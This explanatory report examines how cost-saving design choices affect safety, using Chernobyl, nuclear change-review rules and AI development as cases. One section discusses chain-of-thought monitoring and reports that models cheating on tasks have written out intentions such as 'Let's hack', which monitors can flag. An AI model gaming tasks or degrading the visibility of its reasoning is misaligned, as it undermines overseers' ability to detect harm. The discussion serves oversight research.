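# Safety review of cost-driven design choices in high-hazard technologies and AI development

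## What is a cost-driven design choice, and what does a safety review examine?

A cost-driven choice is a design or operating decision made mainly to save money, time, material or computing, whatever its effect on safety. Engineers make such choices constantly. Most do no harm, but some have contributed to disasters, as savings on fuel and construction did at Chernobyl in 1986. In a safety review, someone with the power to stop a design or a change examines how it affects the chance and severity of harm, and documents the findings. Nuclear power, aviation and the chemical industry have long had rules for such reviews. AI developers are newer to the practice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, twelve companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. It is still an open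 question whether a change made to save money should get the same review as a feature added for safety.

### Safety features and safety functions

A safety feature is a part, rule or process that designers include to prevent or limit harm, such as a relief valve or a fire door. A safety function is a job that must get done for a system to stay safe, whichever part does it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2022), whose safety standards most nuclear countries draw on, condenses the safety functions of a nuclear power plant into three in its *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary*: controlling reactivity (keeping the chain reaction at the rate the operators want), cooling radioactive material, and confining it.

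Ordinary production equipment often performs these functions. The water in a reactor's coolant system carries off the heat used to generate the electricity the plant sells, and it also keeps the fuel from melting. The IAEA therefore counts the coolant system as important to safety, although it is not a "safety system" in the agency's terms. Components of a safety system may also do non-safety work during normal operation. When equipment has several functions, the agency bases its safety class on the most important one. For example, a pump used all year for production and once a decade for emergency cooling is classified by its emergency cooling function.

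A cost-driven design choice can also affect safety, because "cost-driven" describes the reason for a decision and "safety function" describes what a part does. An engineer can therefore weaken a safety function to save money without changing any part labeled as a safety feature.

### Motive and effect

A reviewer can ask why somebody made a change (its motive) and what the change could do (its effect). People answer the central question differently depending on how much weight they give each.

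Under a rule based on motive, the reviewer sorts changes by purpose. Safety features might get a full review and cost-saving changes a lighter check, because nobody intended the savings to alter safety. Or cost-saving changes might get extra scrutiny, because whoever gains from a saving has a reason to overlook its risks. Under a rule based on effect, the depth of review depends on the harm the change could plausibly do, whatever its purpose. A rule based on both would set the depth by effect and use motive for something narrower, such as deciding who may do the checking.

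Nuclear practice tends to judge a change by its effect. The IAEA's *Modifications to nuclear power plants* (2022), a guide for plant operators and regulators, lists eight grounds for assessing whether a plant needs a change, including operating experience, regulatory requirements, improvements in technology and a lack of spare parts. Cost is not on the list, though cost-saving changes could easily fall under "improvements in technology". The agency wants a justification for every change, but it categorises changes by their importance to safety, regardless of the reason for them.

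A rule based only on a design choice's effect has a weakness, because nobody knows the effect before the review. Somebody has to guess it to decide how much review to do, and that person may work for the team that wants the saving. Motive then matters again, as a reason to doubt the guess. Safety proposals and cost proposals also contain different information. A proposal for a new relief valve has to name the hazard the valve addresses, so the reviewer knows where to look, while a proposal for a cheaper part may contain little beyond the price.

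### Three routes from a saving to a loss of safety

Suppose the owner of an apartment block replaces an old boiler with a cheaper one. (The boiler and all its numbers are invented.)

The new boiler has a smaller tank, so it runs hotter and at higher pressure to supply the same number of showers. This saving makes an existing hazard worse, because a burst would release more energy. Another saving, such as switching to a fuel that can leak and explode, might create a new hazard.

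The manufacturer has also used thinner steel, so the shell can now hold only twice its working pressure instead of four times. This saving reduces a safety margin, whereas leaving out the relief valve would have removed a barrier.

Finally, the new model lacks the pressure gauge that the caretaker used to read every morning, so trouble is harder to see. This is the easiest of the three to approve without careful review, because removing the gauge doesn't make a fault more likely, only likely to last longer before anyone acts on it.

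Some arithmetic shows how the savings combine. Risk, in one of the IAEA definitions, is a set of scenarios, each with a probability and a measure of its consequence. A common way to reduce the set to one number is to multiply and add:

R = Σ pᵢCᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of scenario i and Cᵢ the harm it would do. Take the single scenario in which the boiler's pressure control sticks and the shell bursts. Say the control sticks in one year out of 100, the caretaker misses the rising pressure one time in 20, and the old shell then gives way one time in 50. The chance of a burst is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 1 in 100,000 per year. Without the gauge the caretaker misses the problem half the time, and the thinner shell gives way one time in ten, so the chance becomes 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 1 in 2,000. If the hotter, higher-pressure boiler also does twice the damage when it bursts, the expected harm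 has gone up a hundredfold.

No single economy did that. Three reviewers, each comparing one saving with the old boiler, would find increases of two, five and ten times, and all of them would be right. (A real analysis would keep the list of scenarios as well as the total. The agency warns that adding up scenarios with very different consequences is controversial.)

The nuclear guide clearly covers the first two routes. The IAEA wants operators' policy on changes to be based on maintaining the barriers to a radioactive release, and a full assessment has to show that a change "will not introduce new hazards". Visibility is not a separate item among the sixteen that the agency lists for such an assessment, so it would have to be considered under a broader one, such as compliance with the plant's design requirements.

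### The stages of a review

Reviews differ between industries, but the IAEA guide contains the usual stages and will serve as a model.

The first step is screening, a short assessment that decides whether the change needs full analysis or outside approval. The agency wants trained staff to do the screening and an independent safety expert to review the result. It suggests three categories. The top category covers changes that could significantly affect safety or that alter the principles on which the plant was licensed. The middle category covers changes that involve items important to safety but have only a minor influence on safety. A minor change falls in the lowest category if it has no consequences for safety, if it concerns items that the plant does not class as important to safety and that the licensing documents do not mention, or if it is one that, "even if designed or implemented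 incorrectly, could not affect safety".

That last test is demanding. The boiler maker's thinner shell would fail it even if the calculation were correct, because a mistake in the calculation could kill someone. New paint on the casing would pass. The test that relies on an item's existing class is much weaker. If nobody ever classed the pressure gauge as important, its removal could count as minor.

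Engineers analyze any change that screening does not exempt. They work out how the changed part could fail, what its failure would do to other equipment, and how the change would affect each accident that the plant's safety analysis already covers. The agency also wants them to consider what would happen if workers carried out the change badly.

Next, people who took no part in designing or making the change check its scope and consequences. For major changes, the operator may bring in outside reviewers. A safety committee then reviews the results and can move the change to a different category, and the operating organisation has to approve it. Changes in the top category may also need the regulator's consent in advance. The operator informs the regulator of changes in the middle category.

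Follow-up begins with tests before the changed equipment enters service, and the IAEA advises against relying only on the supplier's tests. It continues for the life of the plant through periodic reviews of the cumulative effect of changes. These periodic reviews should reveal the hundredfold increase that three separate reviews of the boiler did not reveal.

The guide does not cover changes that engineers make during a plant's original design and construction, so cost savings in the original design have to come under other rules. It also does not cover routine replacement of a component with an equivalent one. A cheaper substitute counts as equivalent only if it is identical to the original or an earlier safety assessment has found that it meets the same design requirements.

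### Graded approach and safety case

Organisations do not have the resources to review every change in full depth. Under a graded approach, reviewers match the depth of a review to the harm that could follow if the change is wrong. In the nuclear guide, the same principles apply to every category, but the category determines how detailed the review is. A workable reading of "the same scrutiny" is therefore that cost-saving changes and safety features go through the same screening, and those with equal potential for harm then get equally deep reviews.

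A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The IAEA expects it to include the findings of the safety assessment and a statement of how much confidence they deserve. The case for the old boiler might be that it is safe for heating this building because its shell can hold four times the working pressure and the caretaker checks the gauge daily. A reviewer can then identify which of these premises a proposed saving, such as the thinner shell or the missing gauge, would undermine. The reviewer does not need to know why the manufacturer made the change.

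### Language models and chains of thought

A language model is a network of artificial "neurons" arranged in layers, and training sets the strength of the connections between neurons. To write, the model passes the text so far through its layers, picks the next token (a word or a piece of one), adds it to the text and repeats.

Inference compute is the computing a trained model uses each time it runs, and it is the main part of the model's operating cost. According to *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026), inference accounts for up to 90 percent of the energy a model consumes over its life, and each token the model writes increases the energy needed for later ones. A developer's total bill also includes research and the training of new models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, of which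 $2.38 billion went to serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Even so, a saving on each token repeats with every answer the model gives.

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These models may generate orders of magnitude more tokens than ordinary ones on the same test, according to *The Reasoning Tax* (2026). The chain of thought is therefore expensive and an obvious place to cut costs.

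Overseers read the same text to find out what a model is doing. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give a structural reason why this can work. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, a late layer's output can reach an early layer only through the tokens the model writes. A long enough series of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through the text at some point. In practice, models that cheat on a task have often written out their intention ("Let's hack"), which an automated monitor can flag. But the text is an incomplete record, so a harmless-looking chain of thought does not prove that the model is harmless.

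Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell from a model's reasoning and actions what it is doing, including whether it will cause harm. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions for monitoring a model through its chain of thought. The text must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning, people must be able to read it, it must reflect the model's computation, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour in it, and reading it must add to what the monitor learns from the model's actions alone. Developers can measure overall monitorability, and OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in it for its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026.

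Longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor, so shortening them to save money can weaken oversight. Shorter reasoning is not always harder to monitor, however. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports tests in which an experimental model wrote less reasoning than its conventional counterpart but was about as monitorable.

Developers use the chain of thought because it improves answers, but like the reactor's cooling water, it also happens to serve a safety function. If a company shortens it to save computing, no safety feature changes, so under a rule that kept full review for safety features, nobody would have to examine the decision. Korbak and colleagues want developers to consider monitorability when they decide how to train a model and whether to release it. They accept that a developer might sometimes be right to give up a little monitorability, but in their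 example the developer does so to get a model whose aims better match its developers' intentions, rather than a cheaper one.

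## How did economies in fuel and construction contribute to the Chernobyl accident?

At Chernobyl, a saving on fuel made the reactor more likely to run out of control. To get as much energy as possible from each load of slightly enriched uranium, the designers accepted a core in which the chain reaction sped up when the cooling water boiled. The role of savings on construction is less clear, because the surviving documents describe several features that look cheap but don't give the reason for them.

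Most of the evidence comes from the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), written by the agency's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG). In 1986 the group had relied on Soviet officials, who blamed the operators for nearly everything, but by 1992 it put more of the blame on the design. The 1992 report includes two Soviet studies from 1991, one by a commission reporting to the state safety regulator and the other by a working group that included the directors of two institutes that helped develop the reactor.

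### How the reactor worked

Chernobyl's Unit 4 was an RBMK, a Soviet design whose name means "high-power channel reactor". When a uranium atom in the fuel splits, it gives off heat and a few neutrons, which can split more atoms. Only uranium-235 splits readily, and it makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Unit 4's fuel contained 2 percent uranium-235, while the fuel in most Western power reactors contains 3 to 5 percent.

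Neutrons released by fission move too fast to split uranium-235 efficiently, so a reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows them down. The RBMK's moderator was a stack of graphite blocks. Graphite absorbs few neutrons, so the reactor could run on fuel with little uranium-235.

About 1,660 vertical tubes ran through the graphite, each holding fuel. Water entered at the bottom of each tube at about 270°C and boiled on the way up, and the steam drove the turbines. The tubes held the pressure, so the reactor didn't need one huge steel vessel around the core. A machine above the core could replace the fuel in one tube while the reactor kept running.

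The water carried off heat and absorbed some neutrons. In most Western reactors the water is also the moderator, so the chain reaction slows down if the water boils away. In an RBMK the graphite moderator stayed in place, so losing water mainly removed a neutron absorber. No other power reactor combines a graphite moderator with water cooling, according to the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*.

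### Which choices saved money?

The 2019 television drama *Chernobyl* explains the weak fuel, the graphite on the control rods, the missing containment building and the reactor type itself with one line, "It's cheaper." Ivanov (2019) quotes the line in a review and calls the series amazingly accurate. The documents support this explanation for the fuel but partly contradict it for the reactor type.

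In 1967 planners compared three reactors for the Chernobyl site. According to the Soviet commission, the RBMK rated worst on both engineering and economic grounds. The ministries chose a gas-cooled reactor in 1968 but switched to the RBMK in June 1969 because its equipment was easier to get from Soviet factories. The switch may have saved time, which would still make it a cost-driven choice, but of a different kind from buying the cheapest reactor.

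The factories may not have been able to supply a large pressure vessel. *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record*, a blog post that reproduces a longer account, gives this as a reason for the tube design. The post is weak evidence, and it dates the design to the 1950s, whereas the World Nuclear Association dates it to 1964–66. But the explanation fits the planners' preference, since one of the two rival designs, the WWER-1000, needed such a vessel.

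Bastien writes in *RBMK reactors* that engineers originally developed the RBMK to make plutonium for weapons, and La radioactivité's *rbmk reactors* traces the design to the first atomic prototypes. Refuelling during operation suits weapons production because weapons plutonium has to come out of the reactor after a short time. It also lets a power station sell more electricity. *What are the key design features and shortfalls of RBMK-1000 reactor?*, an extract from a 1995 Ukrainian book edited by V. G. Baryakhtar, mentions only this commercial benefit. By the time the Soviet Union built Chernobyl, either the military or the commercial benefit would have been enough reason to keep refuelling during operation.

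Soviet nuclear plants also had to compete with coal, oil and gas. *Soviet Energy Technologies* attributes the country's slow start in nuclear power to fossil-fired stations that looked cheaper. This competition gave designers a reason to economise on fuel. According to the commission, the RBMK responded dangerously to boiling because of "a desire to attain large fuel burnups (i.e. high economic efficiency)". Burnup is the energy that a kilogram of fuel yields before operators replace it.

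Other changes look like savings, but nobody recorded why the designers made them. The 1965 draft had 212 control rods, each with enough absorber to cover the full seven metres of the core, and fuel enriched to 2 percent. The next version had 179 rods and fuel enriched to 1.8 percent. In the final design, most absorbers were five metres long, and the number of rods reserved for emergencies had fallen from 68 to 21. Later units, including Unit 4, had 211 rods of the same short design, 24 of them for emergencies.

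### From a percentage of steam to a runaway reaction

Engineers call the steam bubbles in a reactor's water "voids". The void coefficient is the change in reactivity for each extra percent of the coolant's volume that turns to steam. Reactivity measures how far a chain reaction is from holding steady. If each generation of neutrons is k times as large as the one before, then

ρ = (k − 1) / k

where ρ is the reactivity. At zero the power is constant, and above zero it rises.

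INSAG gives void coefficients that analysts calculated after the accident. For a core full of fresh fuel the figure is −1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per percent of void. For a core in steady refuelling, with a mixture of newer and older fuel, it is between +2.0 and +2.5 × 10⁻⁴. Multiplying by 100 gives a rough figure for the loss of all the water:

- Fresh fuel: −1.3 × 10⁻⁴ × 100 = −0.013
- Steady refuelling: +2.0 to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ × 100 = +0.020 to +0.025

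An increase of 2 percent is very large for a reactor because it is several times β (beta), the small share of neutrons that come from the fragments of a split atom, seconds or even a minute later. Most neutrons appear almost at the instant the atom splits. β is about 0.0065 for uranium-235 and about 0.005 in used fuel, where some of the energy comes from plutonium. Dividing the results above by these values gives −2β for fresh fuel and +4 to +5β for steady refuelling, the figures that INSAG reports.

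As long as reactivity (ρ) stays below β, the chain reaction can't grow without the late neutrons, which slow its growth. At half of β, power jumps at first and then takes several seconds to double. Above β, the prompt neutrons alone are enough, and power grows at a rate of roughly (ρ − β) / Λ, where Λ is the time between neutron generations. With Λ rounded to a thousandth of a second and β at 0.005, a reactivity of 2β gives a rate of 5 per second. Power would multiply about 150 times in one second if nothing else changed, too fast for any operator or the RBMK's control rods to respond.

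The void effect depended on the fuel economy because of absorbers. A new RBMK started up with about 240 extra absorbers fixed in its fuel channels, which soaked up the surplus neutrons from the fresh fuel. As the fuel weakened, operators took the absorbers out so that they could go on using it. That got more energy from the uranium, but it left the water as a larger part of what was holding the reaction back. Measurements at three reactors with 1.8 percent fuel show the change:

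| Reactor | Extra absorbers at first | Void effect at first | Extra absorbers later | Void effect later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leningrad 1 | 211 | −0.22β | 32 | +5.1β |
| Chernobyl 1 | 215 | −0.16β | 39 | +4.9β |
| Chernobyl 2 | 179 | −0.38β | 40 | +5.3β |

When the void effect was around +5β, the power distribution across the core could shift within about three minutes, and operators found the reactor hard to control. In 1976 the authorities decided to raise the fuel's enrichment to 2 percent to make the reactor more stable. Unit 4 had this fuel from the start. But as burnup increased, the void effect in these reactors climbed back towards +5β. On the night of the accident, one extra absorber remained in Unit 4.

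### Control rods, shutdown and containment

Control rods contain boron, which absorbs neutrons. Water also absorbs neutrons, and it would have filled the space left when operators pulled an RBMK rod up out of the core. The designers therefore hung a graphite section, called a displacer, below each rod to keep the water out. The displacer wasted fewer neutrons and made each rod more powerful, because moving the rod swapped a strong absorber for a very weak one.

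The graphite displacer was 4.5 metres long, and the core was 7 metres high. When a rod was fully withdrawn, its displacer sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod started down, boron entered the top of the core and the graphite pushed water out of the bottom. For the first few seconds, the reaction slowed at the top and sped up at the bottom. A scram is an emergency shutdown, and engineers call this effect a "positive scram".

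The rods moved at 0.4 metres per second, so they took about three seconds to clear the lower water column and 18 seconds to go all the way in. They were slow mainly because each one had to push through water in a narrow channel. Their effect depended on their starting positions. According to calculations cited by the commission, an emergency shutdown cut reactivity strongly if the equivalent of 30 rods was already in the core. With 15, it removed less than β in the first six seconds, and with seven, it added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

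Economics also affected the logic of the emergency shutdown system. RBMK plants supplied a large share of the electricity on their grids, and the designers did not want every emergency signal to cut that supply abruptly. They designed the system to reduce power in a controlled way for most faults and to drop all the rods only if the plant lost all power. The commission found that they had analysed the system's effect on electricity supply at the expense of its safety function.

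The containment was limited too. The core sat in a sealed space under a heavy cover plate, with relief pipes that could handle the steam from two burst tubes. If more burst together, the pressure could lift the plate and tear the other tubes apart. Some of the cooling pipes ran outside the leaktight rooms. *Why Is the US So Anxious to Unlearn the Lessons* (Lyman, 2026) quotes a 1986 US government review that found Soviet designers considered pipe breaks credible only below the reactor, and so built no containment around the pipes above it.

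Lyman, who works for an advocacy group critical of the nuclear industry, points out that containments are among the most expensive parts of a conventional nuclear plant. Saving money is therefore a plausible motive for building the RBMK without a full containment, but he offers no document showing that it was the deciding one. It is also unclear how much a full containment would have helped. The Soviet commission said in 1991 that nobody had done serious research on the question.

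### The night of 26 April 1986

The operators were testing whether a turbine could power some of the cooling pumps while it spun to a stop after a loss of outside electricity. The plant should have done this test before Unit 4 entered service in December 1983.

The operators began to reduce power early on 25 April. That afternoon the grid controller in Kyiv asked them to wait, and the reactor ran at half power until 23:10. Xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, builds up when a reactor's power has recently fallen. At 00:28 on 26 April, during a change of control systems, the power dropped to about 30 megawatts of heat, for reasons that are still unclear. The operators pulled out control rods to overcome the xenon and raised the power to 200 megawatts, but the test plan called for at least 700.

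By then the core held the equivalent of about eight control rods. The operating rules required a shutdown at 15, so the operators broke the rules, but they probably did not know at the time how many rods' worth remained. The control room had no display for this number, and the computer that calculated it was 50 metres away and took 10 to 15 minutes. No one had told the operators that the emergency rods might not work below the limit of 15. They thought the limit was there to help them keep the power even across the core. Running at 200 megawatts broke no rule, because the designers had never studied the reactor's safety at low power.

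With all eight main pumps running, a lot of water passed through the core and very little of it boiled. The water entered only about 3°C below its boiling point, so a small increase in power could suddenly create a lot of steam near the bottom. Withdrawing the control rods had also made the void coefficient more positive because, like water, they absorb neutrons.

The test began at 01:23:04. Four of the pumps slowed as the turbine ran down, and the flow of water fell by 10 to 15 percent. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the commission could not find out why. Nearly all the rods started from the top, so their displacers pushed water out of the bottom of the core at the same time. Three seconds later, alarms registered a rapid rise in power. The extra heat made steam, which added reactivity, and fuel began to break up and burst its tubes. At 01:23:49 instruments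 detected pressure in the space around the core. The cover plate shifted and jammed the rods about halfway down. Power had reached roughly 100 times the reactor's rated capacity, according to the World Nuclear Association.

INSAG considers the positive scram a probable decisive factor but says nobody knows for certain what started the surge. Three Soviet computer models of the rods' effect gave peaks of 3.5, 9 and 80 times the initial power, and none reproduced the alarms at three seconds. The void coefficient was dangerous whatever started the surge. INSAG lists other events, such as a pump failure or a burst tube, that could have destroyed the reactor in much the same way because steam added reactivity. The saving on fuel meant that several different events could cause a disaster, and the rods and the operators' decisions probably determined which one happened first.

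### What the designers and reviewers knew

The Soviet sources disagree about what void coefficient the original designers expected. INSAG, citing the working group, says the design documents gave a negative one. The commission says the designers foresaw a high positive one once the fuel reached its normal burnup. Part of the disagreement may come from how the designers analysed a burst pipe. They calculated that reactivity would rise to +2β as the water began to boil and then fall below zero, so the reactor would shut itself down. Calculations from 1980 onwards gave +5β and a runaway reaction.

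Tests at Leningrad 1 from 1973 showed the coefficient becoming positive, which should have led the designers to correct their mistake much earlier. In November 1975, that reactor had an accident that damaged fuel and released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in one tube, but a ministry commission understood that the design was at fault and in 1976 called for work on a faster shutdown system. Nobody built one before 1986, and the staff at Chernobyl never learned the real cause of the Leningrad accident.

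The positive scram effect was discovered in late 1983, during the start-up of a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and of Chernobyl's Unit 4. That December the Kurchatov Institute, the RBMK's scientific manager, warned that the effect was extremely dangerous and proposed redesigning the rods. The chief design engineer's organisation responded in February 1984 by proposing that operators fully withdraw no more than 150 rods. This limit was never added to the operating instructions. The commission judged that it would have done little good, because it still allowed the core to hold the equivalent of only three to five rods.

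INSAG judges that an independent review would surely have found the design's faults, and that requiring independent approval of changes would have done much to prevent the accident. The second point seems more important, because by 1984 the people in charge of the design knew about both the void coefficient and the rods, but nobody outside their organisations could make them act. Until that year the nuclear safety regulator was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. INSAG calls the regulatory regime ineffective and says that it could not counter the pressure for production.

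The rules were fairly good. The commission found breaches of nine articles of the 1974 nuclear safety regulations, one of which dealt directly with the result of the fuel economy. Under that article, a reactor's power coefficient, which combines the void effect with everything else that changes as power rises, should preferably not be positive. If it was, the designers had to prove explicitly that the reactor was safe in every operating condition, whatever their reason for choosing the fuel. The commission found no such proof, and no calculations or measurements of the void coefficient below half power.

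Another article required the safety report to list every departure from the regulations, so that the regulator could decide whether to allow each one. The report for Unit 4 listed none, and three state bodies approved it in 1975. The working group said that this approval was normal and that the design followed the standards of its time. The group's members included the head of the Kurchatov Institute and the head of the institute that designed the reactor. The commission's account is more convincing, because it goes through the articles one by one and cites a 1975 resolution that applied them to this plant.

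### The repairs and their price

Less than six weeks after the accident, Soviet authorities announced the main changes to the remaining RBMKs, which suggests that engineers already knew what was wrong. Operators put 80 to 90 extra absorbers back into each core and kept the equivalent of 43 to 48 control rods inserted in normal running. Together these changes reduced the void effect from about +5β to about +1β. New control rods left no water column at the bottom, and faster drives cut the insertion time from 18 seconds to 12. A separate system of 24 fast rods could remove more than 2β of reactivity in under 2.5 seconds.

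The extra absorbers used up neutrons, so the fuel had to be richer, and the plants moved from 2 to 2.4 percent uranium-235. Neither the IAEA nor the World Nuclear Association gives the price, but it is possible to estimate the materials. If an enrichment plant leaves 0.25 percent uranium-235 in its waste, the natural uranium needed for a kilogram of fuel is

(2.0 − 0.25) / (0.711 − 0.25) = 3.80 kg at 2 percent

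(2.4 − 0.25) / (0.711 − 0.25) = 4.66 kg at 2.4 percent

That is 23 percent more uranium and, by the standard formula, nearly 40 percent more enrichment work. These are real costs for a utility, but they apply only to the fuel, a modest part of the cost of nuclear electricity.

INSAG warned that if operators used the richer fuel to extend the fuel's life, the void effect would grow again and the benefit would disappear. This had already happened once, after the change to 2 percent enrichment in the 1970s. Approving the new fuel once would not have been enough, because the safety gain depended on how long operators left it in the core.

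### Canada's cheaper fuel

Canada's CANDU reactors economise on enrichment even more than the RBMK did, because they run on unenriched natural uranium. Like the RBMK, they hold their fuel in pressure tubes and refuel during operation. Some of the reasons for this design were similar, since Canada had no enrichment plant and its industry could not easily make large pressure vessels.

A CANDU uses heavy water, which absorbs very few neutrons, both as the coolant in the tubes and as the moderator in a separate tank around them. If the coolant boils away, the moderator remains and reactivity goes up. Losing all the coolant would add more than β, so CANDU designers had to deal with the same kind of hazard.

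They did so with two fast shutdown systems, each with its own sensors and logic. One drops absorbing rods into the moderator tank, where they don't have to pass through narrow, water-filled channels. The other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid into the moderator. Either can stop the reaction in about two seconds, and Canadian regulators came to require proof that each could do so alone after a large pipe break. The reactors also have containment buildings. The first units at Pickering, which opened in 1971, had only one fast system, backed by a slower one that drained the moderator. Their owner later had to strengthen their shutdown systems.

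The comparison between the CANDU and the RBMK is not a controlled experiment. The void effect is smaller in a CANDU than it was in an RBMK, and Canadian operators had better instruments and more information about their reactors. Review also did not eliminate the hazard. When the CANDU's developer designed a successor in the 2000s, it chose slightly enriched fuel, partly to make the void effect negative.

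Even so, the comparison suggests that cheap fuel alone was not enough to cause the accident. Canadian designers made a similar saving but had to show that their reactor could shut down faster than the reaction could grow. Showing this requires analysing the fuel and the shutdown system together. An insertion time of eighteen seconds might have been acceptable for a core that lost reactivity as its water boiled, so a reviewer who examined the RBMK's emergency rods without asking about burnup could not have known that they were too slow.

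## How do nuclear regulators decide which changes need review?

In the United States, a nuclear plant's owner makes the first decision about whether a change needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), using the tests in section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.59). The tests concern what the change could do to the plant, not why the owner wants it. British owners also classify their own changes, but they have to consider how much harm could follow if their engineers had made a mistake. American owners mostly accept their engineers' analysis as it stands, and at the San Onofre plant in California that analysis was wrong.

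### Screening and the eight criteria

Every US power reactor has a final safety analysis report, which the owner keeps up to date. It describes the plant and includes the calculations showing that the plant can cope with accidents. The rule in the eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* defines a "change" as a modification, addition or removal that affects a design function, the way people perform or control that function, or an evaluation showing that equipment will do its job.

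Suppose a utility wants to replace a worn cooling pump with a cheaper model. Its engineers first check whether a more specific regulation covers the work. Then they screen the change by checking the safety analysis report to see whether the new pump would do any part of the job worse. If the report assumes 500 litres a second and the new pump delivers 520, the change probably screens out and the utility can go ahead. If there is any shortfall, such as a pump that delivers 480, the engineers have to write an evaluation.

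In the evaluation they compare the change with eight criteria. The utility needs a licence amendment, and therefore the NRC's approval in advance, if the change would:

1. increase the frequency of an accident in the safety analysis report by more than a minimal amount
2. do the same to the likelihood of a malfunction in equipment important to safety
3. do the same to the consequences of such an accident
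4. do the same to the consequences of such a malfunction
5. make possible a different type of accident from those in the report
6. make possible a malfunction with a different result from those in the report
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier against radioactive release, such as the fuel's metal cladding
8. depart from a method of calculation that the report relies on.

A change to the technical specifications, the operating limits attached to the licence, also needs an amendment.

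The utility would apply the same criteria to a pump it chose for reliability as to the cheap one. In terms of the boiler example, the first four criteria cover savings that make harm more likely or more severe, and the next two cover savings that create new hazards. The criteria cover loss of visibility less fully. The safety analysis report includes the actions operators must take in an accident and how quickly they must take them, so removing a gauge they need for those actions would count as a change, but removing one that only helps them notice trouble early might not.

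According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process To Replace* (2014), utilities carried out about 475 screenings per reactor each year but only about five full evaluations, so they settled roughly 99 percent of changes at the screening stage. Utilities must send the NRC a summary of the evaluations at least every two years, and NRC inspectors review a sample of changes every three years. In 2009 the sample included 12 to 25 changes that the utility had screened out. A plant with two reactors would have screened about 2,850 changes over three years, so the inspectors saw fewer than one in 100.

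### Why the NRC allowed small increases in risk

Until 1999, a utility needed the NRC's approval for any change that might increase the probability or consequences of an accident, however slightly. The NRC called such a change an "unreviewed safety question". Read literally, the rule covered increases too small to measure, but many utilities did not apply it that way. Thompson (1997), in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, acknowledged that industry practice differed in places from what the NRC's staff expected.

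The disagreement had become acute in 1996. For years, the Millstone plant in Connecticut had unloaded hot fuel from one reactor faster than its safety documents allowed, which shortened its refuelling shutdowns. The NRC then examined more closely how utilities were using the rule. The commissioners told their staff to draft a rule that would permit "minimal" increases, according to an NRC staff paper (1999), and the staff dropped the term "unreviewed safety question". Enforcing the literal wording of the existing rule instead would have brought a large number of applications about trivial changes. The revision, the first in more than 30 years, also added definitions clarifying which changes a utility could screen out.

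The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, defined "minimal" numerically in guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2000. Under this guidance, a change needs approval if it more than doubles the chance that a component will malfunction. Without approval, a change may raise the dose the utility has calculated for an accident by at most a tenth of the gap between that dose and the regulatory limit. For example, if a plant's worst accident would give a person at the site boundary 10 rem (a unit of radiation dose) and the limit is 25 rem, the gap is 15 rem, so one change may add up to 1.5 rem.

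The next change starts from 11.5 rem, because the rule treats earlier changes as part of the safety analysis report. After n changes that each use the full allowance, the dose is

D = 25 − 15 × 0.9ⁿ

Ten such changes would bring the dose to 19.8 rem, nearly double the original figure, without the NRC having approved any of them. That is still below the limit, and real changes seldom use the whole allowance. But someone has to track the total, and the natural time is when the utility submits its updated safety analysis report. The inspector general examined NRC project managers' reviews of 21 of these updates. The managers had finished five within the required 90 days, and only two of the reviews mentioned changes the utility had made under 10 CFR 50.59. Two project managers said the work was a low priority.

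### Equipment that is not "safety-related"

US regulations also separate "safety-related" equipment from the rest. This is the equipment a plant relies on during and after certain accidents to keep the reactor's cooling system intact, shut the reactor down and keep it shut down, or limit the radiation dose outside the plant. It must meet strict quality-assurance rules, so it can cost several times as much as an ordinary commercial part. Owners therefore have a financial reason to keep this class small.

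This division is weak because a failure in ordinary equipment can start an accident or keep safety equipment from working. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, pumps that supplied water to the steam generators but were not safety-related stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open. A control-room light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. Other instruments also misled them, and they cut back the flow from the emergency cooling system, which was working. More than two hours passed before someone shut a second valve (the block valve) behind the first, and about half the core melted.

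The relief valve was not classified as safety-related either. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that this was because the block valve could close the line if the relief valve failed. The block valve was not classified as safety-related because it had the relief valve in front of it. Each decision looks reasonable alone, but together they left nobody responsible for making sure that the line would close.

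The NRC has since reduced the problem. Since the 1990s, its maintenance rule has covered ordinary equipment whose failure could disable safety-related equipment or cause an emergency shutdown. In 2004, the NRC let owners sort equipment a second time, by its contribution to risk, which can raise the requirements for an ordinary part and lower them for a safety-related one. Part 53, a voluntary set of licensing rules for new reactors that the NRC approved in March 2026, makes an estimate of accident probabilities central to the classification itself, as Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear*. This should catch a case like the two valves if the analysts include the valves in their model.

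### The British test

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation attaches 36 standard conditions to each nuclear site licence. Condition 22 covers modifications to existing plant. The licensee must classify every modification that may affect safety according to its safety significance, document why it is safe and, where appropriate, divide it into stages. The regulator can require the licensee to obtain consent before starting a stage.

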